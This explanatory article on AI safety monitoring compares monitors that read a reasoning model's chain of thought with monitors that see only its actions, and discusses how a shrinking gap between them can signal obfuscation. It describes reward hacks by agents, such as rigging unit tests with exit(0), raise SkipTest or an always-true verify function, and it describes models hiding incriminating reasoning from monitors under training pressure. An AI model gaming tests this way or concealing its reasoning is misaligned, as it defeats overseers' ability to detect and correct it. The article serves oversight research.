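# The gap between reasoning monitors and action-only monitors as a sign of obfuscation

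## Reasoning traces, monitors and training pressure

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers a question or takes an action. This text is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers commonly use a second AI system, called a monitor, to check the trace for signs of misbehaviour. A monitor that reads the trace often catches misbehaviour that a monitor that sees only the model's actions and final answers misses. The monitor gap is the difference between their catch rates. If the gap shrinks after further training, one possible reason is obfuscation, in which the model has learned to remove or disguise the evidence in its trace while it continues to misbehave.

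### How training produces a trace

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of human writing. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it by trial and reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, described the procedure in detail for one family of models. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model generates 16 complete attempts, each consisting of a trace and an answer. A program scores the attempts by comparing the answer with the correct one or by running the submitted code against test cases. The algorithm then works out how far each attempt's reward *r* lies above or below the average of its group:

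advantage = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes an attempt, including its trace, more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only in this way, went through 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew steadily longer. The only part of the reward that depended on the trace was a check that the reasoning was between the right tags.

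A reasoning trace can contain things that the answer does not. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the trace to a model's activations, the internal numerical states from which it computes each word. Outcome-based training shapes both only through their contribution to a well-rewarded answer, so it does not penalize a plan to cheat for appearing in the trace. The same plan is unlikely to survive in the answer, because developers train answers to look helpful and harmless.

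It remains to explain why the plan should appear in readable language at all. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, give an argument from probability. Human writing supplies the model's starting habits, so the traces that help it most are likely to be in human language. Suppose the model must get some software tests to pass, and can either write the feature properly or rig the tests. Once its trace contains a sentence about skipping the tests, rigging them is the more natural continuation:

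p(hack | trace) > p(genuine fix | trace)

If the hack then earns the reward, training strengthens the sentence and the hack together.

How far one can rely on this depends on whether the model needs the trace. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of reasoning in the trace from the propensity to do so. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model has already written, so a sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning has to go through the trace. On easier tasks, the model tends to write its plan down but could manage without doing so. A simple hack is probably one of these easier tasks, so training can remove the incriminating sentence and leave the hack mostly intact.

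### An example of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success instead of doing the task. In one case from Baker and colleagues, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) had to repair a code repository. Its reward depended on unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should. The agent wrote in its trace that the tests checked only one function and that a genuine solution would be hard. It then proposed to "fudge" the matter and rewrote the function `verify` so that it always returned true. The tests passed, and the agent received the same reward as for a working repair.

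A careful reviewer could find this hack in the code alone, but would first have to work out what `verify` ought to do. With the trace, the reviewer can be almost certain that it is a hack. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) extends the argument to larger tasks, where a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code may be very hard to find by reading the code, and much easier if the trace contains "Let's hack". This is a prediction, and it assumes that models will keep stating their intentions in traces as openly as they did in 2025.

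### Three views of the same run

The full transcript of a run contains the reasoning, the tool calls (such as commands and file edits) and the final output. An action-only monitor sees the tool calls and outputs but not the reasoning. A reasoning-only monitor sees only the reasoning, and a full-transcript monitor sees everything. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) call these scopes action-only, CoT-only and all-messages in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*.

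Other work uses these terms more loosely. Baker and colleagues use "CoT monitor" for a full-transcript monitor when they compare it with an action-only one, but for a reasoning-only monitor in their later experiments with penalties. The distinction affects how to interpret the gap. A full-transcript monitor has all the evidence an action-only monitor has, plus the reasoning, so it should rarely do worse. A reasoning-only monitor has different evidence, and its recall can easily fall below that of an action-only monitor. The cleanest comparison changes only what the monitor is given. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models that learned to hack coding tasks, did this by running the same monitors on the same transcripts with and without the reasoning.

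The vocabulary for scoring monitors is easiest to see in an invented batch of 1,000 runs, of which 100 contain a hack.

| | Flagged, of 100 runs with a hack | Flagged, of 900 innocent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-transcript monitor | 80 | 18 |
| Action-only monitor | 50 | 18 |

Recall is the share of misbehaviour that a monitor flags. In this example it is 80% for the full-transcript monitor and 50% for the action-only one, so the monitor gap is 30 percentage points. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent runs that a monitor flags, which is 18 of 900, or 2%, for both. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 80 of 98 (about 82%) for the full-transcript monitor and 50 of 68 (about 74%) for the action-only one. In OpenAI's best-known measurement, recall was 95% for the full-transcript monitor and 60% for the action-only one.

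Precision depends on how common misbehaviour is, so it is a poor guide to what training has done to a trace. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 runs contained a hack and the full-transcript monitor kept the same recall and false-positive rate. It would flag 8 hacks and about 20 runs without one, and its precision would drop to 29% without any change in the monitor or in how openly the model reasons in its traces.

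Many monitors give a score, which counts as a flag if it is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so comparing two recalls means little unless the false-positive rates match. *It's Just a Small Weapon* sets each threshold to give a 2% false-positive rate on runs in which the models passed the original tasks before the training that taught them to hack. One of its two benchmarks had 187 such runs. Two per cent of 187 is fewer than four, so a handful of unusual runs can shift the threshold and therefore the recall.

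All these figures require a ground-truth label for each run, independent of the monitors, that records whether misbehaviour occurred. If the full-transcript monitor supplied the labels, its recall would be 100% by construction. In their penalty experiments, Baker and colleagues used a mechanical check that counted a run as cheating if the agent's final code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. The check doesn't use the trace, so it suits a comparison of monitors. However, it misses other hacks, such as writing the expected answers straight into the code. When a monitor correctly flags one of these, the flag is counted as a false alarm, so the measured precision is a lower bound.

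### Direct and indirect pressure on the trace

R1-Zero's reward ignored the content of its reasoning, but developers sometimes apply direct pressure, which is a reward or penalty computed from the content of the trace during training. Guo and colleagues applied two kinds when they trained R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so they added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the trace that were in the target language. They also trained with a safety score that covered the entire response, including the reasoning, although their helpfulness score covered only the final summary. The language reward probably makes a trace easier for a monitor to read. The safety score is riskier because it can penalise the kind of sentence that a monitor looks for.

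Direct pressure can also arise by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

Indirect pressure is training on outcomes, outputs or length that changes the trace without grading its content. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that penalizing only outputs can change the reasoning. First, the same weights usually produce both the trace and the output, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also come to write safe-looking traces. Second, each word depends on the words before it, so a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely, and training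 reinforces the trace along with the rewarded output.

Training can also put pressure on reasoning traces more slowly. Korbak and colleagues point out that if human raters see the traces, their preferences can enter the reward models used in later training. Baker and colleagues worry that they may have created similar pressure by repairing training environments whenever the monitor exposed a hack, because the hacks it missed kept earning reward. They had found no empirical evidence of this effect. The two groups classify length penalties differently. Korbak and colleagues list shorter traces among the aims of direct supervision, while Baker and colleagues count a length penalty as an implicit pressure. Such a penalty depends on a trace's length rather than its content, so it fits better under indirect pressure.

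The most obvious use of direct pressure is to punish a model for reasoning about misbehaviour, but this can also reinforce misbehaviour that the trace doesn't reveal. Suppose an attempt earns 1 if the tests pass and a reasoning-only monitor raises no flag, and 0 otherwise, which is essentially the rule Baker and colleagues tried. Suppose also that of 16 attempts at one task, 4 write the feature properly, 6 hack the tests and reveal it in the trace, 2 hack the tests with nothing incriminating in the trace, and 4 fail. Without the monitor, 12 attempts earn the reward, including all 8 hacks. With the monitor, only the 4 proper solutions and the 2 silent hacks earn it. The mean reward is then 0.375, and the DeepSeek formula gives all six the same advantage of about +1.29, while the other ten get about −0.77.

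The penalty discourages hacks that the model announces in its reasoning. But it favours each silent hack as much as each proper solution, because both get the same reward. Which of the two grows faster depends on which is easier for the model to learn, and on a hard task with fragile tests that may well be the silent hack. Baker and colleagues found that their agent cheated less, but that the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

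### Absent information and unreadable information

A monitor can miss a hack because its input contains no evidence of the hack or because it fails to interpret the evidence that is there. Baker and colleagues separate these failures by defining their terms relative to one property of the model's behaviour, such as whether a run hacked its tests. Monitorability is how well a given monitor can predict that property from its input. A trace is faithful with respect to the property if it contains all the information relevant to predicting it, and legible to a particular monitor if that monitor can use the information.

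Faithfulness in this sense is a weaker requirement than the usual definition, under which a trace must accurately represent the process behind a model's answer. Probably no text could do that in full. The trace also doesn't have to cause the behaviour. If a model chose a hack entirely in its activations and then described it accurately, the trace would be just as useful to a monitor.

Their example is a model that prefers a man to a better-qualified woman because of her sex. If its trace leaves out the reason, no monitor can recover it from the trace. If the trace gives the reason in French, a monitor that reads only English will miss it, but a bilingual one would succeed. Baker and colleagues reserve the word "obfuscating" for a trace that steers the monitor towards the wrong conclusion, for instance by offering an innocent reason for the choice. Obfuscation in the broader sense also includes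 a trace that only omits the reason, provided that training caused the omission and the misbehaviour continues.

Other papers draw a similar distinction. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists two ways a trace can become unusable: the model writes no reasoning, or it writes reasoning in an encoded form. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score legibility and coverage, where coverage means that the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Coverage doesn't guarantee faithfulness about misbehaviour, because a trace could contain every step needed to reproduce a piece of code and still omit that the aim was to cheat on the tests.

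Trying other monitors can help tell the two failures apart, but only a success settles the question. If one monitor fails and another succeeds on the same traces, the information was there and the first could not read it. If every monitor fails, the information may be missing, or nobody may yet have built a monitor that can find it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) tested models trained with flawed rewards. Replacing a weak monitor, gpt-4.1-mini, with the stronger gpt-5.6-luna raised the paper's two monitorability scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. The paper concludes that a better monitor helps only when the trace contains information that predicts the rewarded behaviour. The small gains make missing information the more likely explanation, but testing one stronger monitor cannot establish it.

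A full-transcript monitor outperforms an action-only monitor when the reasoning trace contains evidence that the actions lack and that the monitor can read. A single training run can change the trace, the actions and the kinds of misbehaviour that the model attempts, so any of these changes could explain why the full-transcript monitor loses its advantage.

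## The OpenAI training run that showed a large gap

Baker and colleagues measured the monitor gap while OpenAI was training a frontier reasoning model. They published the result in March 2025, and it is still standard evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps with monitoring. For example, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites it among the findings that motivate monitoring reasoning traces as a safety measure.

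The agent belonged to the same class of models as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. In each task, it had to make all the unit tests pass in a partly written code repository. It alternated between reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing files. The researchers used a simple prompt to make GPT-4o, a weaker general-purpose model, monitor the agent. They ran it both as a full-transcript monitor and as an action-only monitor.

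During training, the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its environments. The first was `exit(0)`, a Python command that ends a program and reports success. A bug in the environments let the agent quit this way before all the tests had run and still collect the reward. The second was `raise SkipTest`, which raises an exception that Python's standard testing library provides for skipping tests that don't apply, for example on the wrong operating system. The agent raised it in functions outside the tests, which made the tests count as skipped instead of failed. OpenAI's chart of the run has a large spike for each hack, then a collapse after the team noticed the hack and patched the environments by hand.

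| | Full-transcript monitor | Action-only monitor | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, `exit(0)` | 93% | 40% | 53 |
| Recall, `raise SkipTest` | 97% | 80% | 17 |
| Recall, both hacks together | 95% | 60% | 35 |
| Precision, both hacks together | 77% | 81% | −4 |

The same chart separates the hacks that both monitors caught from those that only one caught. The band for hacks that only the action-only monitor caught is barely visible, so adding the reasoning gained many new catches and lost almost none of the old ones. This was not guaranteed, since a long trace could also distract a monitor or lead it to dismiss a correct suspicion.

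### Why the gap was three times as large for one hack

The full-transcript monitor's recall differed by four points between the two hacks, while the action-only monitor's differed by 40. The gap between the monitors therefore varies almost entirely because one hack is harder to recognise in code than the other.

This is likely because `exit(0)` is an ordinary line that many legitimate scripts end with. To recognize it as a hack, the monitor has to infer that the program will stop before the tests finish and that the environment will count this as a pass. `raise SkipTest` is easier to recognize because its name describes its purpose and it looks out of place outside test code. Both hacks are easy to recognize when the trace shows the agent planning to avoid the tests.

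The joint gap of 35 points therefore depends on the mixture of hacks. Each monitor's joint recall is halfway between its recalls for the two hacks, so the hacks must have roughly equal weight in the joint figure. With the same separate recalls, the joint gap would have been about 46 points if the agent had used `exit(0)` four times as often as `raise SkipTest`, and about 24 points if it had used `raise SkipTest` four times as often as `exit(0)`.

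### Labels from a string match

Both hacks were simple and uniform enough that Baker and colleagues could label the runs afterwards by searching for telltale strings. These labels don't depend on either monitor, so they are a fair basis for comparing the monitors' recall.

String matching is a rougher basis for measuring precision, which the paper treats as approximate. The search finds only two known hacks, so, as in the penalty experiments, correct flags on other kinds of cheating count as false alarms and lower the measured precision. String matching can also mislabel an innocent script as a hack because it contains `exit(0)`. A monitor that flags the script is then counted as correct, and one that doesn't flag it loses recall.

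Given the precision figures, the full-transcript monitor raised about 123 flags for every 100 labelled hacks, of which 95 were correct and 28 were not. The action-only monitor raised about 74, of which 60 were correct and 14 were not. If both sets of figures come from the same runs, the full-transcript monitor had about twice the false-positive rate, so part of the 35-point gap may come from a looser standard for flagging. But the extra flags counted as false could also be real hacks of other kinds, which the full-transcript monitor was better placed to notice. The string labels can't show which explanation is right, and comparing the monitors at matched false-positive rates would require labels for the other hacks.

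The 95% recall also reflects a selection effect. The researchers could only search for hacks that somebody had already discovered, and the monitor that read the reasoning had helped to expose them, so one would expect its recall on them to be high. Both monitors would have missed a hack that the agent never mentioned in its reasoning and that looked innocent in the code, and the table would not include it. The 95% covers only two known hacks, and recall on all the cheating in the run was probably lower.

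### The evidence was in the actions

The string search ran on the agent's code, where a few characters were enough to identify each hack. The action-only monitor received those same characters but failed to interpret them. For these two hacks, the gap measured how much the reasoning helped GPT-4o understand code it already had.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on the paper, Zvi Mowshowitz wondered why the action-only monitor had not done better against such obvious hacks. Part of the answer is that whoever wrote the string search already knew that `exit(0)` exploited a bug, whereas the monitor had to discover this from a long sequence of edits and commands. Such transcripts remain hard to judge. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that combines eleven public datasets on reward hacking, found that even its four strongest detectors were less accurate on the two sources that involve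 many turns of tool use.

A developer could have given the action-only monitor the same hindsight by adding one line to its prompt describing the two hacks. That would probably have raised its recall substantially and narrowed the gap, with no change in the agent, its traces or its rate of cheating.

*Learning to Be Monitored* argues that making reasoning more monitorable requires adding relevant information to the traces, not just improving the monitor. That is good advice when traces leave things out, but the action-only monitor in this run already had enough information and needed to interpret it better.

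### How much the choice of monitor matters

In an appendix, Baker and colleagues also replaced the GPT-4o monitor with the smaller and weaker GPT-4o-mini. This comparison holds the transcripts fixed, so any difference in recall comes from the monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) later did the same with many monitors, all monitoring GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and monitors that reason did better when they were allowed to reason for longer. GPT-4o does not produce a reasoning trace before it answers, so it was much weaker than the best monitor that could be built only a few months later.

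A stronger monitor could widen the gap instead of narrowing it. In a further test on transcripts from o4-mini, OpenAI found that extra reasoning by the monitor improved its results faster when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and answers. In the 2025 training run, though, the full-transcript monitor had little room to improve. It missed 5% of the labelled hacks, while the action-only monitor missed 40%. An upgrade that halved the misses of both would raise their recalls to 97.5% and 80% and narrow the gap from 35 points to 17.5.

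Results on other hacks also suggest that actions can contain much of the evidence. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 3,632 hacks and 2,352 legitimate attempts by three frontier models in 331 hackable command-line environments. They scored a language-model judge by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen legitimate attempt, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's AUC was 0.97 when it saw the agents' reasoning and 0.92 when the reasoning was removed.

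Even that difference overstates how much the reasoning contributes. The agents in this dataset hacked because a passage in their prompt encouraged them to, and their traces refer to it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which uses the same data, reports a judge AUC of 0.947 on a sanitized version that keeps the reasoning but removes the prompt. Compared with that score, removing the reasoning lowers the AUC by about 0.03.

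However, a small drop in AUC can come with a large drop in recall. Removing the prompt lowered AUC by only 0.02, but the judge's recall at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 82% to 62%. A 0.03 difference in AUC could therefore still mean a large monitor gap at the low false-positive rates a developer would want.

The judge's performance also depends on which agent it monitors. When it couldn't see the agent's reasoning, its AUC was 0.95 on hacks by GPT-5.4, 0.93 on those by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.88 on those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. So an action-only monitor may look better or worse just because a developer has switched to a different agent model.

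How a monitor was built can also distort the comparison. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* trained a small classifier on transcripts rich in reasoning, which scored an AUC of only 0.62 on a test roughly equivalent to removing the reasoning. The paper notes that the classifier had learned to rely on the reasoning, so its low score doesn't show how well a detector trained on actions could do. GPT-4o had no such training, which makes the 2025 comparison fairer in this respect, but that comparison still used only one general-purpose model with one simple prompt.

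Monitors can differ widely in performance. On the main track of *RH-Detect*, off-the-shelf language models had AUCs from 0.817 to 0.962, a range about three times the drop that Bercovich and colleagues measured when they removed the reasoning. The comparison is loose because the two benchmarks contain different material, but it still makes a monitor gap hard to interpret without knowing which model did the monitoring.

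### Hacks that nobody could label

The agent also found hacks that worked only on particular problems. Mowshowitz relays several examples from the paper. In one, the agent decompiled Java files that contained the solution and had accidentally been left in the environment. In another, without having seen the tests, it wrote code that would search the repository for the test file at runtime and extract the expected value. It also replaced pandas, a large data-analysis library, with a stub, and sometimes it simply returned the values the tests expected.

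These hacks are too varied to find by searching for a single string. To label them, someone would have to read each run and decide what an honest solution would have looked like, and Baker and colleagues had no ground truth for them. The monitor flagged examples, but nobody knows how many it missed, so we can't calculate recall for either monitor or the gap between them.

The gap on these hacks could be larger or smaller than 35 points. An action-only monitor might easily catch decompiling, which takes a conspicuous command, but it could miss a hard-coded return value, which can pass for an ordinary constant unless the reader knows the task well. The table also doesn't test OpenAI's prediction about larger tasks, because both of its hacks involve very simple code.

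### A baseline from a single run

The run is good evidence that, in at least one case of frontier training, reading the agent's reasoning let a weaker monitor catch far more of the real hacks that the agent found for itself. It also shows that the agent often stated its intentions in readable words, since otherwise the traces could not have helped so much.

These figures aren't enough to serve as a baseline for detecting obfuscation. The table pools early and late training into one figure for each hack and monitor, so it doesn't show whether the gap was stable, growing or already shrinking. The team couldn't measure the same hacks later because it had patched them. A single run also can't show how much the gap would vary by chance between otherwise identical runs.

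This comparison also didn't vary how training treated the reasoning, since it included no second agent trained in the same environments with pressure on its trace. The same paper does include an experiment with a penalised trace, but it used a different environment and a reasoning-only monitor, so the 35-point gap is not a baseline for that experiment.

A developer who measured a gap of 20 points in a new model would need an earlier measurement with the same monitors, prompts and false-positive rates, on the same kinds of hack, before treating the drop from 35 points as a sign of obfuscation. A gap can be this small even when the reasoning is still easy to monitor. Baker and colleagues measured only 17 points for `raise SkipTest`, in an agent whose reasoning revealed 97% of those hacks.

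## How the gap between two monitors can close

The monitor gap is the difference between two recalls, so a change in either one can close it. For a batch of runs that contains *H* hacks,

gap = (hacks the full-transcript monitor catches − hacks the action-only monitor catches) / *H*

The gap is the share of hacks that only the full-transcript monitor catches minus the share that only the action-only monitor catches, since hacks that both catch cancel out. It shrinks if the full-transcript monitor catches a smaller share of hacks or the action-only monitor catches a larger one. This can happen even if both monitors and the model's way of reasoning stay the same. *H* counts whatever hacks the model attempts, so the gap can shrink if the model attempts more hacks that are easy to recognise from its actions.

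### What an ideal monitor gains from the trace

Let *V* stand for whether a run contains misbehaviour, *A* for its actions and outputs, and *C* for its chain of thought. An ideal monitor computes the exact probability of misbehaviour from its input and flags the most suspicious runs until it reaches an agreed false-positive rate. Such a monitor does at least as well with *A* and *C* as with *A* alone, because any rule for flagging runs by *A* can also be applied to the full transcript by ignoring *C*. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call this freedom to ignore an input "optional ignorance" and use it to prove that extra input never worsens an observer's best predictions.

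The two ideal monitors tie if the trace adds no information about misbehaviour to someone who already knows the actions. In the notation of information theory,

I(V; C | A) = H(V | A) − H(V | A, C) = 0

The entropy H(V | A) measures how uncertain someone who knows the actions still is about whether the run contains misbehaviour. The difference between the two entropies is the conditional mutual information. It is zero exactly when the trace never changes the probability of misbehaviour, that is, when P(V | A, C) = P(V | A). Each run then gets the same probability from both monitors, and they flag the same runs.

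If the conditional mutual information is above zero, the trace changes the probability of a hack for some runs, but a monitor that reads the trace won't necessarily catch more hacks. Suppose the probability is 90% given the actions alone, and the trace raises it to 99% in some runs and lowers it to 70% in others. A monitor that flags everything above 50% will flag all of these runs with or without the trace.

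Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) assume in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that the property a monitor looks for, such as whether code bypasses its unit tests, depends only on the prompt and the output. An ideal monitor that has the task and the code would then get no further information about that property from the reasoning trace, so the gap between ideal full-transcript and action-only monitors would be zero, however openly the model reasons.

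The assumption fits `exit(0)` and `raise SkipTest`, which a string search could find in the code, better than it fits misbehaviour that depends on intention. A wrong figure in a report, for example, could be a mistake or sabotage, and the trace may hold the only evidence of which it was. Anwar and colleagues doubt that their model covers properties of the process that produced an output. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to the trace helped when an agent's reasoning revealed a side task that its tool calls did not.

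If the ideal gap for simple coding hacks is zero, most of OpenAI's 35-point gap must come from the limits of GPT-4o as a monitor. Xu and colleagues offer a way to describe those limits, using the example of intercepted encrypted messages. By Claude Shannon's standard definition of information, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing.

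Usable information is the improvement in prediction that the best observer in a given class can get from an input. Processing data cannot add Shannon information, but it can add usable information, as decryption does. Similarly, a sentence in a trace explaining that `exit(0)` will end the program before the tests finish adds usable information for a monitor that can't work this out from the code.

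A monitor built on a language model also can't reliably ignore part of its prompt, so in practice a monitor that sees the full transcript can do worse than one that sees only the actions.

### Why a reasoning-only monitor can fall behind

A reasoning-only monitor can't fall back on the actions, so even an ideal one has no guarantee of matching an action-only monitor. Anwar and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, the advantage runs the other way:

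0 ≤ action-only accuracy − reasoning-only accuracy ≤ √(2 · I(V; A | C, X))

Both accuracies are for ideal monitors, and both monitors see the prompt, *X*. The ideal gap is therefore zero or negative if the reasoning-reading monitor sees the trace but not the actions. It can be far below zero only if the trace does not determine what the model will do and the misbehaviour depends on that choice. In the paper's example, the trace describes a correct recursive algorithm, but the program crashes if the model later decides to copy a large matrix at every call.

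In practice, reasoning-only monitors can outperform action-only monitors, because a trace may contain more usable information than the code does. But a negative gap after training is weak evidence of obfuscation, because the traces may leave out the implementation details the misbehaviour depends on, and may have left them out before training too.

### Four outcomes with almost the same gap

This example is invented, but its starting recalls match the 95% and 60% that OpenAI measured. Before further training, 1,000 runs contain 200 hacks. The action-only monitor catches 120. The full-transcript monitor catches the same 120 and 70 more, and both miss the remaining 10. The developer then trains the model further and measures both monitors again on another 1,000 runs. The table shows four possible results.

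| | Hacks | Action-only monitor catches | Full-transcript monitor catches | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 120 (60%) | 190 (95%) | 35 |
| A. The model conceals its reasons | 200 | 120 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 0 |
| B. The hack has become routine | 200 | 120 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 0 |
| C. The subtle hacks have gone | 125 | 120 (96%) | 124 (99%) | 3 |
| D. The action-only monitor has improved | 200 | 184 (92%) | 190 (95%) | 3 |

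In outcome A, the model hacks as often as before, but training has removed the incriminating sentences from its traces. The full-transcript monitor then has to rely on the actions, so it catches only what the action-only monitor catches.

In outcome B, the hack is missing from the trace because the model no longer needs to reason about it. Early in training, the model had to work out that quitting early would pass the tests, and that reasoning appeared in its trace. After thousands of rewarded repetitions, it may write `exit(0)` as automatically as it writes an import statement.

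Outcome C is a real improvement. Training or repairs to the environments removed 75 hacks, nearly all of which the action-only monitor used to miss. In outcome D, the developer has upgraded the action-only monitor or told it which hacks to look for, and the model hasn't changed.

The gap nearly vanishes in all four cases, but the recalls behind it differ. Full-transcript recall drops from 95% to 60% if the model conceals its reasons or hacks out of habit. If the subtle hacks disappear or the action-only monitor improves, full-transcript recall stays high and action-only recall rises to nearly the same level. Readers therefore learn much more if a developer publishes both recalls rather than only the difference. The number of hacks then distinguishes the last two cases, since it is 125 if the subtle hacks disappear and 200 if only the monitor improves.

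The table does not distinguish concealment from habit. Both could also produce the same false-positive rates, and therefore the same value for any score built from these figures, such as g-mean², which multiplies recall by the share of innocent runs that the monitor does not flag. A reasoning-only monitor would do badly in both cases. The cases differ in whether the model still relies on reasons that it leaves out of the trace, and only tests that measure more than the number of runs caught can establish that.

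The developer misses 70 more hacks in either case, but the remedies differ. If a penalty on the trace led the model to stop stating its reasons there, removing the penalty and retraining might bring them back. If the model no longer needs to reason about the hack, there is no missing reasoning to restore, so the developer has to improve the action-only monitor or fix the environment.

Even a close reading of the traces may not show whether an agent is hiding its reasoning about hacks or no longer reasoning about them. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the agent trained with a penalty continued with hacks "that it did not explicitly reason about", which fits both explanations. Their case for concealment also relies on the fact that the agent had been trained with a penalty.

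Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, say the gap can shrink because the trace has become too poor to help or because action-only methods have improved. These explanations cover outcomes A, B and D but not C, in which the model attempts different hacks while the quality of the traces and monitors stays the same. They also argue that work on preserving readable traces matters less in either case. That follows if action-only monitoring has improved, but if training has damaged the trace, repairing it could recover detection of 70 hacks in this example, which is a reason to give the work more priority.

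The disclosure Davies and Bearman propose would still help. They ask developers to report results for action-only, reasoning-only and full-transcript monitors in each threat scenario, along with an overall figure. A drop in reasoning-only recall would suggest concealment or habit rather than an improved action-only monitor. Reporting each scenario separately would make it harder to mistake a change in the kinds of misbehaviour for a change in the traces.

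### The same outcomes without labels

Outside specially built environments, a developer often has no ground truth. Without it, the developer can't know the number of hacks or the percentages in the table, only the number of runs that each monitor flags.

Excluding false alarms, the full-transcript monitor flagged 190 runs before training. After training, it flags 120 if the model conceals its reasons and 124 if the model has stopped the subtle hacks. In both cases, hacking appears to have fallen by more than a third. The difference of four flags is too small to distinguish the two cases, because a count of about 120 in 1,000 runs varies by about 10 between batches by chance. A false-positive rate of 2% would add 16 or 17 false alarms in each case, which would not make the counts any easier to tell apart.

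If the model is concealing its hacks, it still hacks in 20% of its runs and the developer misses 80 hacks, but if it has really improved, it hacks in 12.5% of its runs and the developer misses one.

The two monitors now flag the same 120 runs if the model conceals its reasons, and differ on only four if the subtle hacks are gone. Agreement between monitors is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Once the trace contains nothing incriminating, the full-transcript monitor relies on the same evidence as the action-only monitor and misses the same hacks.

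Checking a random sample of unflagged runs would help more. With concealment, 80 of the 880 unflagged runs contain a hack, so a reviewer who examined 100 of them would find about nine on average. With real improvement, only one of the 876 unflagged runs contains a hack, so the reviewer would probably find none. The check works only if the reviewer can recognise hacks that both monitors missed, which may take hidden tests or a lot of time per run. It also can't distinguish concealment from habit, because both leave the same 80 hacks unflagged.

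### When the outputs or the hacks change

The gap can close if a model's reasoning moves out of the trace and into its visible output. For example, the model might start to explain its plan in code comments or in messages to the user. An action-only monitor sees this text, so its recall would rise as if the developer had upgraded the monitor, even though the developer has changed nothing. But the visible text may be less informative than the trace it replaces. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared six models and found that, on covert tasks, models aware of monitoring hid misbehaviour more effectively in visible reasoning than in their hidden traces.

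Outputs can also become less informative. Wang and colleagues studied looped models, which pass each word through the same layers several times, and varied the number of passes from four to eight. On three tasks where the answer had to account for an extra condition in the prompt, the reasoning-only score hardly changed but the action-only score fell significantly. The final answers became shorter, while the traces still discussed the condition explicitly. Wang and colleagues don't regard this as evidence of intentional concealment.

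On a logic task, by contrast, the smaller model's reasoning-only score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% when the prompt told the model not to reveal that it had used a hint. Averaging over all the tasks would obscure both effects.

Changes in the mixture of tasks or hacks can have an even more misleading effect. The overall gap is a weighted average,

overall gap = Σ (share of hacks of kind *k*) × (gap for kind *k*)

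so it can fall even if the gap widens for every kind of hack. In OpenAI's run, the gap was 53 points for `exit(0)` and 17 for `raise SkipTest`, which averages 35 if the two have equal weight. Suppose later training makes the traces slightly more revealing, so that the gaps rise to 56 and 20. Suppose also that the developer has fixed most of the environments where `exit(0)` works, and it now makes up only a tenth of the hacks. The overall gap becomes 0.1 × 56 + 0.9 × 20, or about 24 points. It has fallen by 11 points although the reasoning has become more useful for catching both hacks.

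Recalculating the new gap with the old half-and-half mixture gives 38 points, which corrects the false impression. This correction requires measuring the gap separately for each kind of hack, and it doesn't work for a hack that appeared only after training, because there is no earlier gap to compare with.

Repairing environments can change the mixture of hacks less visibly. Baker and colleagues worried that repairs might favour hacks that neither monitor catches. If so, both monitors' recall would fall and the gap between them would shrink, without any change in how the model reasons about a given hack.

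### A gap measured on 20 hacks

Successful training leaves fewer hacks, which makes the gap harder to measure. Suppose only 20 remain, and the full-transcript monitor catches every hack the action-only monitor catches, plus three more. The measured gap is 3/20, or 15 percentage points.

If the action-only monitor catches no hacks that the full-transcript monitor misses, the gap is an ordinary proportion, and its exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 points. The result is compatible with an almost complete loss of the full-transcript monitor's advantage or with no change from 35 points. The same 15-point gap on 200 hacks would have an interval of about 10 to 21 points, which excludes 35.

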